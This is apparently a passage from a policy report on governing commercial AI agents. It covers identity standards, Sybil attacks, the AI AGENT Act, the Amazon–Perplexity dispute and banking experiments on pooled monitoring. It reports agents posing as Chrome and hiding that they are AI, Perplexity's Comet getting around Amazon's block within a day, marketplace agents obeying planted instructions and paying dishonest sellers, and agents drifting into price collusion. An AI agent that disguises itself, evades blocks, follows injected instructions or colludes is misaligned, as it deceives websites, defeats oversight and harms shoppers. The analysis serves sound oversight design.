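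The open web also has powerful private gatekeepers. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, manually approves each bot on its "verified" list, according to its *Bot Traffic Worldwide*. Chen and colleagues found that Cloudflare and a competitor, Akamai, handled traffic for 49 percent of the sites they tested and accounted for 75 percent of the refusals of AI agents. An agent on the open web may not need a hub operator's permission to trade, but it often needs one of these companies to let it reach a site.

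### How many agents identify themselves

The most obvious objection to voluntary standards is that agents can ignore them, and many do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), the latest systematic count, covers 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Only seven published stable names and network addresses that websites could use to recognize them. Six presented themselves as the Chrome browser and connected from addresses like those of ordinary users. For 21, the researchers found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. These figures come from public documents and correspondence with developers, not from watching the agents' traffic, so some agents may disclose more than their makers say.

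Any program can claim to be ChatGPT, but cryptographic signatures let a website confirm which service sent a request. With a protocol called Web Bot Auth, an agent service signs each request with a private key and publishes the matching public key on its own domain (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). In the agent index, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

Adoption has grown since then. Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around October 12, but few carry a signature so far (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*). Meta's decision matters a great deal for coverage because, by November, Muse was sending most of the AI agent requests that one security firm observed (Southern, 2026, *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*).

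As in a hub, a valid signature does not show that the clinic approved the purchase. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for agreements between websites and agents, notes that the group responsible for Web Bot Auth adopted a draft of the protocol in September. The group still needs a standard way to show that someone has delegated authority to an agent, and how much. The signature also does not prove that a language model is involved, because a simple script can use an agent's authenticated identity, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out.

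Thousands of people may share one agent service, so a website that blocks the service because one user committed fraud also blocks everyone else. According to Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, a new identifier called a Hashed User ID lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. The site would not need to learn the person's name.

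### The cost of being honest

Websites often refuse agents that identify themselves. Chen and colleagues tested 4,705 popular websites with programs that differed only in the name they gave. About 21 percent of the sites refused a program that called itself ChatGPT's page reader but accepted one that called itself Chrome. Refusals were rarer on less popular sites, at roughly 8 to 11 percent for agents that fetch pages for users. On a smaller sample of sites, 61 percent of AI agents' refusals disappeared when the same program claimed to be Chrome.

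Proof of identity made a large difference. The researchers used Anthropic's real page reader, which connects from addresses the company has published, to request 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it. It received 77 percent of them. Sites blocked only 2 percent, and most of the other failures occurred because the reader declined to fetch the page. Many sites apparently block impostors rather than AI agents in general.

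This should encourage supporters of shared standards, because it means websites already reward agents that can prove who they are. But the test covered one large company that owns its network addresses. A small developer or a person running an open-source agent at home usually has no such proof, and gets better access by pretending to be a browser. Chen and colleagues think signed requests would help, because these requests don't need a published range of addresses.

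Websites are also bad at catching disguised bots. Rijo (2026) reports in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* that DataDome, which sells bot protection, sent ten kinds of automated visitor to 21,491 sites, and 65.3 percent of the sites let all ten through. DataDome benefits from such findings, but they are consistent with disguise being easy on the web.

Which agents identify themselves matters more for catching misbehavior than what share of them do. If fraudsters avoid identification, 80 percent of agents could carry verifiable IDs yet commit only 30 percent of the fraud. Even perfect tracing through those IDs would then miss 70 percent of the fraud.

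Supporters of open networks reply that hubs have a coverage problem too, since agents can trade outside them, and that voluntary standards can become nearly universal if they are cheap and convenient. Reid and colleagues cite Let's Encrypt, a free automated service that made encryption normal across the web by issuing the certificates websites need for it. They add that no equivalent exists for agents, and that no single party has the standing or funding to create one.

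Another reply is that businesses can demand more identification as the stakes rise. Hadfield and colleagues point out that people need ID to open a bank account but not to pay cash. A supplier could let anonymous agents browse its catalog but ask for a verified owner before shipping a $6,000 machine. This should work reasonably well at checkout, where the supplier can ask every buyer for the same proof. It works less well for browsing or posting reviews, because a site that cannot tell a disguised agent from a person would have to demand ID from people too. Governments could also make registration mandatory, as some supporters of open-access hubs propose.

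### Fake identities and inflated reputations

Shared identity standards are vulnerable to Sybil attacks if one person can obtain many valid identities. A dishonest supplier might register a hundred agents that praise one another. Each signature would be genuine, and the clinic's agent would see a business with a hundred satisfied customers.

Reid and colleagues find signs of this on Moltbook. The platform had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, or about 88 agents per person. Some people may have good reasons to run many agents, so the ratio does not show how many were deceptive. It is also not evidence against open networks alone, because Moltbook is a single platform and its central position did not prevent mass registration.

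The standard reply is to tie every agent to a verified owner and count each owner once. If a hundred reviews lead back to the same company, a reputation system can treat them as one. This defense depends on how carefully someone checks the owners. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) describes a version of NANDA's index that lets users log in with a Google account and control their own listings. The login protects a listing from strangers, but one person can open several Google accounts. Stronger checks use government documents, phone numbers or bank cards, and Reid and colleagues note that these are hard to scale.

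Privacy makes the problem harder. Hadfield and colleagues propose "pairwise" identifiers, which normally means that an agent shows a different one to each counterparty. Like the privacy measures proposed for hubs, this hides useful patterns along with private data. Honest suppliers could not tell that they had all dealt with the same fraudster unless the registry linked the identifiers for them. A registry that can do this has some of the knowledge and power that supporters of open networks hoped to keep from a central operator. Competing registries would limit that power, but a fraudster could register once with each.

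Reputation scores can be misleading even when every identity is genuine. Reid and colleagues say that language models tend to give praise more weight than criticism when summarizing what agents say about one another. They recommend that platforms reward negative reports and let outsiders audit the scores. As of August 2026, they knew of no working reputation system that did both and also resisted fake identities.

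A hub has an advantage here because it can count completed orders and disputes itself instead of relying on what agents report. An open network could come closer by accepting reviews only with a signed receipt for a real purchase. The hundred fake customers would then have to buy something, which costs money if each sale incurs fees. Two separately owned companies could still trade back and forth to build up each other's records. A hub operator might notice the circular trades, but no one on an open network sees the whole population of agents by default. Reid and colleagues suggest that participants could pool their data to look for such patterns, though the methods are at an early stage.

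## The case for hubs that must admit any registered agent

A platform that controls who can enter can keep out dishonest agents, but it can also keep out competitors by claiming they are dishonest. A middle position would still restrict entry but not let the platform choose whom to admit. A public authority would register agents, or the companies behind them, and the platform would have to serve everyone on the register. Open banking already works roughly this way.

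### Licensing and directories in open banking

Before open banking, budgeting apps often asked customers for their bank passwords and logged in as them. The bank could not reliably tell the app from the customer, and it had a commercial reason to block apps that competed with its own services. The European Union's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, gave the firms behind these apps a legal right of access. Britain built its open banking system on the same rules.

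A firm first applies to its national financial regulator. It describes its business, its security controls and the people who run it, and takes out insurance or a comparable guarantee. Firms that start payments face stricter conditions than firms that only read account data. The regulator lists successful applicants in a public register, and each firm obtains a digital certificate that contains its authorization number and the services it may provide. The bank checks this certificate when the firm's software connects. In Britain, banks can also confirm a firm's status in a shared directory.

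The bank must then serve the firm without first requiring a contract, which it could use to stall a rival. It may refuse a licensed firm only for documented reasons connected with unauthorized or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to the regulator immediately. This lets the bank act in an emergency while the regulator reviews its decision.

If the regulator withdraws a firm's license, the certificate should stop working at every bank. Brexit is a large-scale example, although it did not involve misconduct. When Britain's transition period ended on December 31, 2020, British firms lost the right to access accounts in the EU, and the European Banking Authority had called for their EU certificates to be revoked. Britain's regulator changed its own rules so that the firms could use other certificates at British banks. The episode shows how widely a removal can reach. But everyone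 knew the date months ahead, so we can't infer from it how quickly a regulator would notice and remove a fraudulent firm.

The model also suits banking better than shopping. A licensed firm can do only a few things with an account, and a regulator can check in advance whether it does them securely. An AI agent in an online store might search, bargain, post reviews and change settings, so an advance check is less useful for predicting what it will do.

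### What the AI AGENT Act would require

A US bill would apply a similar approach to AI agents. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* as a discussion draft on June 29 and introduced it on July 21. The details below come from the draft and may have changed, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same main components in the introduced bill.

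The draft covers consumer-facing services, such as stores, social networks and personal finance sites, that have had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The dental clinic's equipment supplier would be far too small to be covered, so it could keep refusing agents or admitting anonymous ones.

Suppose a shopper wants a startup's agent to buy running shoes from a store large enough to be covered by the draft. The store would have to maintain an interface for such agents and let them act on the same terms as the shopper. Before using the interface, the startup would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The FTC could let it do so by attesting to its own compliance. The FTC or an approved certifier would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not specify whether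 the agent could operate in the meantime. If it could, a dishonest company might have six months of access before anyone checked its registration.

Certifiers would publish standards and periodically assess whether agents met them. A certified agent would be presumed to comply with the law unless evidence showed otherwise. The FTC could not recognize a certifier if a single agent company or platform owned it, controlled it or provided most of its revenue. That rule addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but a certifier could still depend on fees from many agent companies, all of which would prefer a lenient certifier.

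The agent would have to protect the shopper's data, follow instructions and not benefit itself at the shopper's expense. It could hand its authority to another company's agent only with the shopper's specific permission, and the second agent would take on the same duties. The shopper's agent would also have to record its actions in real time and show the shopper the records on request.

Shoppers, stores and agents could complain to the FTC. The FTC could deregister the startup, and it would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

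The store could cut off an agent if its provider had not registered, if the agent repeatedly facilitated fraud, or if the shopper withdrew consent through the official procedure. For other risks, the store would set privacy and security standards and file them with the FTC, which would publish them. If the store refused an agent under those standards, it would have to explain why to both the startup and the FTC. The startup would get a provisional 14 days to fix the problem, during which the store could keep the agent out. The startup could then appeal, and the FTC could order the store to admit the agent if the refusal was arbitrary or lacked support.

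Stores could charge reasonable fees for heavy use. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour.

The bill has made little progress. The U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* lists Warner as its only sponsor and shows its referral to the Commerce Committee on the day he introduced it. Davis Wright Tremaine later described it as pending there. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, Warner will have to reintroduce it.

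### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

The case for requiring hubs to admit any registered agent depends partly on whether platforms cite security to exclude rivals. Amazon's dispute with the AI search company Perplexity is a good test because both companies have argued the point in court.

Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. According to Moez Kaba (2025), who set out Amazon's complaints on its behalf in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Comet presented itself as Google Chrome, and Perplexity refused Amazon's request in August 2025 to identify the agent. Amazon then blocked the agent, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. Kaba also cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet to steal data, and argued that Amazon could not manage that risk if it could not recognize the agent.

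Other complaints in the letter had little to do with security. Kaba wrote that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method and that it did not let customers add a product to an existing delivery.

Perplexity told the court that Amazon wanted to eliminate a competitor. In a filing quoted by Courthouse News, it argued that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising and can't be persuaded to buy more. Amazon does have competing products, including its shopping chatbot, Rufus, and a feature under test that buys products from other companies' websites, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. In August 2025, Amazon also told bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to stay out of parts of its site.

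Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. A district judge barred Comet from the store in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit paused that order about a week later, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and lifted it on August 4 in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

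The decision depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots on the shopper's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the shopper accessed Amazon, using a tool. They also found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing and its evidence of harm to shoppers weak, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). On September 10 the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

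The ruling leaves Amazon other ways to exclude agents. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges' statement that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and a footnote that leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon has since taken that approach in court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint relying on contract law on September 21, a day after it began blocking Meta's Muse agent.

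Amazon's objections to Muse are similarly mixed. Amazon says the agent does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, but also that agents bypass the personalized parts of its shopping pages. Meta says Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

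The dispute partly supports the claim about gatekeepers. Amazon had a commercial motive, and some of its objections were openly commercial. But the judges were deciding whether its evidence justified an early ban, not whether its security concerns were sincere. Amazon also had a real grievance. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block its assistant. But Amazon had already told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome, so an honest label would only have made them easier to exclude.

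The AI AGENT Act would separate these issues. Perplexity would have to register to use the access point for agents. Amazon could refuse Comet over a hijacking flaw, but it would have to publish the standard Comet had failed, and it could not reject Comet for ignoring product recommendations. The FTC would still face hard judgments, because prompt injection is a weakness of language models in general, and a store could write a security standard so strict that no rival's agent could meet it. The bill allows only standards that are reasonably necessary, so the FTC would need someone with the expertise to judge which ones are.

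### What registration adds to catching misbehavior

The most useful effect of a duty to admit may be that agents would have less reason to hide. Chen and colleagues found that agents with honest labels are now often refused. If registered agents had a right to enter, honest companies would gain by identifying themselves, and more agent activity would be recognizable. Registration would also give investigators a company to contact. Deregistration could then shut that company's agents out of every covered platform's agent interface.

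But registration mainly vets companies, and much misbehavior comes from agents whose makers are honest. If the agent pays $140 for the shoes when the shopper's limit was $100, the store sees only a valid order. The FTC doesn't see the purchase at all, because it keeps a register of agents, not a record of their transactions. To catch the overspending, someone would have to compare the shopper's instructions with the agent's records. The draft also lets users have records deleted, which protects their privacy but could help a fraudulent user destroy evidence that the store does not hold.

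Warner's office says admitting only registered agents would guard against apps like "This Is Your Digital Life," which collected Facebook data that ended up with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. That example shows the limits of screening apps on entry, since Facebook had allowed the app onto its platform and the worst misuse came later, when its developer passed the data on.

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers, argues that the technology for governing agents in this way does not yet exist, because nobody can reliably record what an agent did and why. This may not matter much for the overpriced shoes, since the draft calls only for a record of actions and a receipt would show the breach. It matters more for the duty of loyalty. If an agent picks a seller that pays its maker a commission, it may have favored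 its maker or misjudged the shopper's taste, and Goodman warns that investigators may struggle to tell which.

Goodman also doubts that the FTC is independent enough to run the register. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. An administration could therefore pressure the FTC to favor or punish particular companies. Open banking regulators can face political pressure too, but a register covering shopping, social media and personal finance would be a more tempting target. Goodman does not consider the bill hopeless, and thinks capable institutions could improve auditing methods.

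Deregistration may also be too blunt to use often. If 200 of a company's two million users used its agent for fraud, removing the company would stop those 200 from using the agents' entrance, but would also take the service away from the other 1,999,800. The draft also requires people who run agents for their own use to register as providers. That could help trace open-source agents running on home computers. It could also bring the FTC an enormous number of applications, and the draft leaves the agency to decide how carefully to check who is applying.

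The bill also does not settle who pays when a registered agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a traveler who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The bill leaves open whether the booking binds the traveler, and how the traveler, hotel, platform and agent company should divide a loss if the agent exceeded its authority. It would only set up a group of federal agencies to propose ways to prevent harm to businesses and the government.

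Open banking has a clearer rule for unauthorized payments. The bank normally refunds the customer by the end of the next business day, then recovers the money from the firm that started the payment if that firm was at fault. The bank and the firm therefore both have a financial reason to look for suspicious payments. The rule would not fully fit the hotel case, because the traveler did authorize a booking, but a different one.

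A more basic problem is that some agents could avoid registering. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and deal with a platform "as" the user, which is how Comet works. The appeals court's decision suggests that developers of such agents are not liable for hacking, at least on the facts in Perplexity's case. If Amazon also loses its contract claim, Comet could keep shopping on Amazon without registering, and other companies would have less reason to register their agents.

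## Does a central view detect more than participants see alone?

A platform can learn from registration which company is behind an agent, but not what thousands of agents are doing collectively. Supporters of hubs think an operator who sees all the traffic will notice misbehavior that no participant could recognize from its own records. Supporters of open networks think participants can detect enough of it alone or by sharing what they know, without giving one body a view of everything. Most of the evidence comes from banking, where researchers have compared banks that look for money launderers separately with banks that look for them together.

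### Misbehavior spread across many accounts

Some misbehavior looks innocent to everyone who sees only part of it. Suppose a thief hides $90,000 by splitting it evenly among ten accounts at five banks, and the account holders forward it through other accounts to a single one abroad. Each bank sees two customers each receive $9,000 and send it on, which people do for many honest reasons. Only someone who can follow the money from bank to bank sees one sum split up and recombined. Investigators call these intermediate transfers layering.

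An attack on AI agents can spread in a similar way. Reid and colleagues describe planted instructions that pass from one company's agent to another's. One company might notice an unexpected request to an outside service, and another a strangely worded action by its agent. Each event looks like a small local fault, and neither company knows what the other noticed.

Reid and colleagues call the general problem a "population-scale monitoring gap". A company can have complete records of its own agents and still be unable to see the wider pattern they are part of. In their example of price collusion, several large retailers sell the same goods in an online marketplace that forbids collusion, and each tells its agent to maximize profit. The agents learn from one another's price changes that undercutting is unprofitable, and prices settle well above the competitive level. A retailer that checked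 its own agent would find no messages to competitors and no order to collude.

Reid and colleagues suggest two ways to catch this. The marketplace could require retailers to monitor their agents' written reasoning and report signs of coordination. If the reasoning revealed nothing, the marketplace could look for sellers whose prices rise together and automatically suspend their agents. The second method works in their example, but they did not test it. The operator would need to know the sellers' costs to rule out an honest explanation for matching prices, and those costs do not normally pass through a marketplace.

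A single actor can also pretend to be several. If one seller runs five agents under different names, a shopper's agent may collect five quotes and conclude that the market is competitive. Ownership checks would expose this unless the seller has registered the agents under other people's names. In that case, the hub's operator could look for agents that change prices at the same moment or send their earnings to the same account.

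A central view does not help catch misbehavior that leaves its evidence in one place, such as an agent breaching a spending limit that the hub has never seen.

### Why false alarms matter as much as detection

A wider view can help find more of the bad transactions and clear innocent ones that look suspicious in isolation. Clearing innocent transactions can matter more when misbehavior is rare.

As an invented example, suppose participants make 1,000,000 transactions and 100 of them are bad. The participants' separate monitors detect 40 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flag 1 percent of the innocent ones. That gives 40 hits and 9,999 false alarms, so about one flag in 250 is correct. A pooled monitor that detects 60 percent and wrongly flags 0.2 percent produces 60 hits among about 2,060 flags, or one in 34. If each flag takes ten minutes to review, total review time falls from about 1,670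 hours to 340.

Most of that improvement comes from the lower false alarm rate. If pooling had raised the detection rate to 60 percent without reducing false alarms, reviewers would still have to read about 168 flags for each real case. If it had cut false alarms to 0.2 percent without raising the detection rate, they would read 51. Reviewers who find one real case in 250 flags may also start to dismiss flags without reading them carefully, and so catch fewer real cases.

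Whether pooling really produces gains of this size is a matter for experiments, and the main ones have used artificial data.

### Project Aurora

*Project Aurora* (2023) is a study by the BIS Innovation Hub, a research arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. The project generated artificial payments between people, businesses and financial institutions in several countries, and hid laundering schemes among them. It then tested five detection methods on three views of the same data: one institution at a time, one country at a time, and all the countries together. One method used fixed rules like those many banks use. The other four were machine learning models, including a graph neural network, which learns from the connections between accounts as well as the accounts themselves.

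The fixed rules, applied one institution at a time, found no more than 25 percent of the launderers. The graph model with the cross-border view found about 80 percent.

That comparison changes both the software and the view. Machine learning models that saw only one institution's data found more than twice as many launderers as the rules did. So at least 25 of the 55 percentage points between the worst and best results came from software that a bank could use alone, and at most 30 came from the wider view. The wider view had a clearer effect on false alarms. Compared with the rules, most of the models that learned from labeled examples cut false alarms by about 40 percent with one institution's data and by about 75 percent with a national view.

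The researchers also tested whether institutions could get these benefits without exposing their customers' data. They first tried encrypting everything and analyzing the encrypted data, but the files were too large to process. Instead, they encrypted personal details and added random noise to the payment records. With this protection, they found about 75 percent of the launderers using a single cross-border pool and about 60 percent using separate national pools.

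Another arrangement used federated learning, in which each institution trained a model on its own payments and shared only the resulting adjustments to the model. This found slightly under 70 percent of the launderers, more than the national pools did. It is the study's best result for supporters of open networks, because no one had to see all the traffic. But it reduced false alarms by only 40 percent, about the same as machine learning within a single institution. It could also miss the links between launderers, so an investigator might learn that three accounts were suspicious without learning that they belonged to the same ring.

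### Project Hertha

A later experiment used a stronger baseline and found a much smaller benefit. In *Project Hertha*, the BIS Innovation Hub's London center and the Bank of England simulated a year of retail payments in one country, with 308 million transactions and 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks. They added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, based on published reports and expert advice.

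This time the banks and the payment system used equivalent machine learning models. Each could flag 1 percent of accounts, so an approach that found more illicit accounts also raised fewer false alarms. A bank had full data on its own customers, including their cash and card activity, but none on customers elsewhere. The payment system had data on payments between all the banks, but only the time, amount, purpose and coded account identifiers.

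The researchers trained the models on seven types of scheme and withheld three others to test how well the models handled unfamiliar ones. The table gives the share of illicit accounts that each approach found.

| | Familiar schemes | New schemes | All schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 52% | 33% | 44% |
| Payment system alone | 48% | 31% | 39% |
| Banks using the payment system's risk scores | 57% | 41% | 49% |

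The central view alone did slightly worse than the banks, which knew their customers well but could not see the whole network. Combining the two worked better than either alone and helped most with new schemes. It doubled detection accuracy for some complex schemes involving many accounts at different banks, but was much less useful for schemes that involved few accounts or mixed bank transfers with cash. The BIS Innovation Hub calls the overall improvement "material, but small" and describes the payment system's analysis as a supplement to the banks' own monitoring.

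Banks that relied entirely on the payment system's scores did worse than if they had ignored them. Banks did best when they fed the scores into their own models, which learned from past investigations when the scores were reliable.

Better software could shift the advantage toward the central view. A repeat of the test used a newer deep learning model and measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as the model finds more illicit accounts and flags fewer innocent ones. On new schemes, the payment system's score rose from 0.10 to 0.23, ahead of the banks' 0.19. Combining the two raised the score only slightly, to 0.24. Across all schemes, the banks still kept a narrow lead.

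Aurora's headline result is more impressive than Hertha's largely because Aurora used a weaker baseline, comparing a connected system running modern software with isolated institutions using fixed rules. Hertha examined what a central view adds when participants already have good tools and know more about their own customers. That is closer to the choice facing designers of agent hubs. A company that deploys an agent can see its instructions and often its written reasoning, while the hub's operator sees only what the agent sends. A hub could see more than Hertha's payment system because it could also read the agents' negotiations, but free text is harder to analyze than the fixed fields of a payment message.

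The models in the table learned from labeled examples of laundering. Hertha also tested models that had no examples and looked only for unusual behavior. These found 6 percent of illicit accounts, compared with 39 percent for the payment system in the table, and between 92 and 95 percent of their flags were wrong. An agent hub would open with few or no confirmed cases to learn from. Its operator could plant misbehavior in test markets, but a model trained on those cases might not recognize real misbehavior. The operator would also need the participants it monitors to report what their investigations found, as banks must in Hertha's design.

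### SWIFT's trial with 13 banks

Hertha's payment system monitored the transactions that passed through it, but in SWIFT's trial the banks did not share their transactions. Swift (2025) describes the trial, which involved 13 financial institutions and ten million artificial transactions. The banks used federated learning, as in one of Aurora's arrangements, to train a shared model for spotting unusual payments. The model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as one trained on a single bank's data. In a separate test, banks used privacy technology to check one another's information about suspicious accounts in real time.

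SWIFT's announcement does not give the detection rates behind the word "twice", which could mean a rise from 5 to 10 percent or from 45 to 90 percent. It also does not mention false alarms, so the result cannot be compared directly with Hertha's. Because the model was tested on known frauds, the trial does not show whether cooperation helps detect new ones, for which the benefit in Hertha was largest.

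In the trial, the model was trained inside each bank and SWIFT coordinated the work, so the result is not evidence for a central monitor. Companies on an open network could train a model the same way if they agreed on a coordinator and recorded their agents' transactions in compatible formats. They would also have to trust one another's contributions, because a dishonest participant could submit misleading updates.

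SWIFT said it would recruit more banks and then run a second phase with real transactions. That phase matters because the criminals in all three experiments were simulated. Aurora's researchers assumed that laundering patterns would stay the same, but real launderers change their methods when banks start to catch them. The experiments are better evidence of how different views compare than of the detection rate a hub would achieve.

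### The Dutch banks that pooled real transactions

Five Dutch banks went further and combined real data. ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank founded Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL) in July 2020 (Siegers, 2024, *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands*). Like Aurora, they reasoned that any one bank has a limited view of money laundering. AML Intelligence (2023) reports that criminals launder an estimated €16 billion in the Netherlands each year, often through networks spread over several banks.

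The banks supplied a year of transactions for joint analysis in a pilot. According to ACAMS's *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead With Joint Transaction Monitoring*, they planned to build one payment-screening model instead of five, and eventually to share data as close to real time as possible. Compliance staff could also exchange the names of companies they suspected of being part of a larger scheme.

The project soon drew privacy objections because, to find a few launderers, it had to analyze the payments of many people who were not suspected of anything. Privacy organizations called it mass surveillance, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher. When the government proposed a law to let banks share transactions, the Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded that the government had not shown the sharing to be necessary or proportionate.

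European law then settled the matter. While negotiating a new anti-money-laundering regulation, EU member governments had agreed that each country could decide whether to allow this kind of sharing, but that option was later dropped. In April 2024 the Dutch finance minister told the Dutch parliament why (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van der Lee* (2024)). The European Parliament wanted the same rules everywhere, the European Commission feared that financial firms would move to whichever country had the loosest rules, and the Netherlands was the only member state insisting on the option.

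The final regulation allows joint monitoring, but on narrower terms. PONT Data&Privacy's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken* explains that banks may share transactions only when a high-risk client is involved, and that supervisors must inspect the arrangement in advance. The minister said that TMNL could continue if it met all the requirements. O'Donoghue (2024), in *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*, reports that the banks decided its existing model could not meet them and began winding TMNL down in July 2024 while looking for a model that would. The new rules do not apply until July 10, 2027, according to the Dutch central bank's *European AML/CFT framework*.

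The limit to high-risk clients protects most customers from having their payments pooled, but it also makes pooling much less useful. The ten people who each forward $9,000 in the earlier example might not look high-risk to any of their banks. If banks may share only the accounts they already consider high-risk, the joint monitor will miss some of the networks that no bank could find alone.

In *Implementation of anti-money laundering legislation only justified if proven effective* (2026), the Dutch privacy regulator comments on the bill that will put the European rules into effect and asks for a mandatory evaluation and stronger safeguards. The demand is reasonable but hard to meet in advance, because banks can measure the benefit of pooling real data only by pooling some of it. One way around this would be to run a time-limited trial and publish a comparison with the banks' own monitoring.

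A hub for AI agents could still be legal in Europe despite TMNL's closure. The regulation concerns the duties of banks and similar firms to look for money laundering, and many agent transactions will be between companies. A hub already handles its participants' transactions, whereas the Dutch banks had to send theirs to a new organization. But an operator that carries a message to complete a sale may need a separate legal reason to analyze it for signs of misconduct. The minister told parliament that even a bank transfer can reveal someone's politics or religion, for example when it pays for party membership. A shopper's conversation with an agent about medicine or travel could reveal much more.

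Other countries are more willing to pool payment data. Five banks in Singapore have begun combining transactions so that AI can look for scams that a single bank might miss, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026). The country's central bank plans to begin studying a shared detection system in 2027. The project could provide the real-world test that the artificial data cannot, especially if the banks record what their separate systems would have caught.

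### What experiments with AI agents add

Experiments with agents show that some patterns are visible only in the aggregate, but they have focused more on how agents behave than on who can detect these patterns. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market where customers' agents search for businesses, talk to the businesses' agents and pay for services such as meals and home repairs. The initial experiments involved 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. All the models tested strongly favored the first offer they received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better offers. Some models also followed instructions planted by dishonest businesses and sent them payments, while others resisted.

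A customer would have trouble noticing the preference for first offers. The agent has bought a suitable meal at a plausible price, and the customer can't tell from one purchase whether it would have chosen differently if the offers had arrived in another order. Someone with records of many purchases, including the rejected offers, could find the pattern easily. A marketplace operator has those records, but so does a company that supplies the same agent to thousands of customers, so the pattern could be found without a hub.

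The researchers also knew which choice was best, because they had created the customers' needs and the businesses' offers. A real operator would have to guess whether a customer accepted a more expensive offer because of manipulation, habit or taste. The experiment therefore gives no detection rate for a marketplace monitor.

The collusion experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, set in a Cournot market, comes closer because its enforcement program was a working monitor that logged its findings and penalties. Collusion fell sharply, but this does not show that the program's central view helped, because the firms' output was public. Either firm or an outsider could have worked out that the two firms were dividing the market. The program added a watcher that had no share in the profits and could impose fines. A regulator could do the same job on an open network whose prices and quantities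 were public. The argument for a hub is stronger when the relevant data is private, as it is in most negotiated sales.

Hertha's design would suit a direct test with agents. Researchers could plant known misbehavior in a simulated market and let each participant's monitor see its own agent's instructions, reasoning and messages. A hub's monitor would see every transaction but none of the private instructions. If the participants' monitors were limited to the same total number of flags as the hub's, researchers could compare which kinds of misbehavior each view catches and measure how much combining the views helps. They could also test federated learning to see how much of the benefit remains without a central record.

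The agents in such a test would need to come from different organizations. Reid and colleagues point out that collusion and deceptive bargaining arise when agents have genuinely different interests, and that one company cannot accurately simulate agents whose design it does not know. They say researchers are actively working on shared test environments, where several organizations enter their own agents and all receive the results.

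## What a hub does not see

Aurora and Hertha planted laundering schemes in payments that their monitors could read. A hub's operator can't count on misbehavior being so easy to observe. A hijacked or deceived agent may send an order that looks properly authorized, and an agent can do its damage where the operator can't see. Sceptics argue that these two gaps can cancel out the benefit of watching everything in one place.

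### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

The sceptics' best-known example of a crime that looked authorized is the theft from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016. Bangladesh Bank kept dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and sent its payment orders over SWIFT. Das and Spicer, who reconstructed the theft for Reuters later that year, report that hackers obtained the login of a SWIFT operator at the bank, installed six types of malware and tested their access for over a week. On Thursday, February 4, after most staff in Dhaka had left for the weekend, the hackers sent 35 orders totaling $951 million.

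| Orders | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $850 million | The New York Fed did not pay |
| 1 | $20 million | Paid toward an account in Sri Lanka, then returned |
| 4 | $81 million | Paid to accounts in the Philippines, mostly lost |

The New York Fed said SWIFT had "fully authenticated" the orders, according to Reuters' *Here’s How the Fed Defended Allegations of Stolen Bangladesh Funds* (2016). Authentication showed that the orders came through Bangladesh Bank's connection with a valid login, but not who was using that login.

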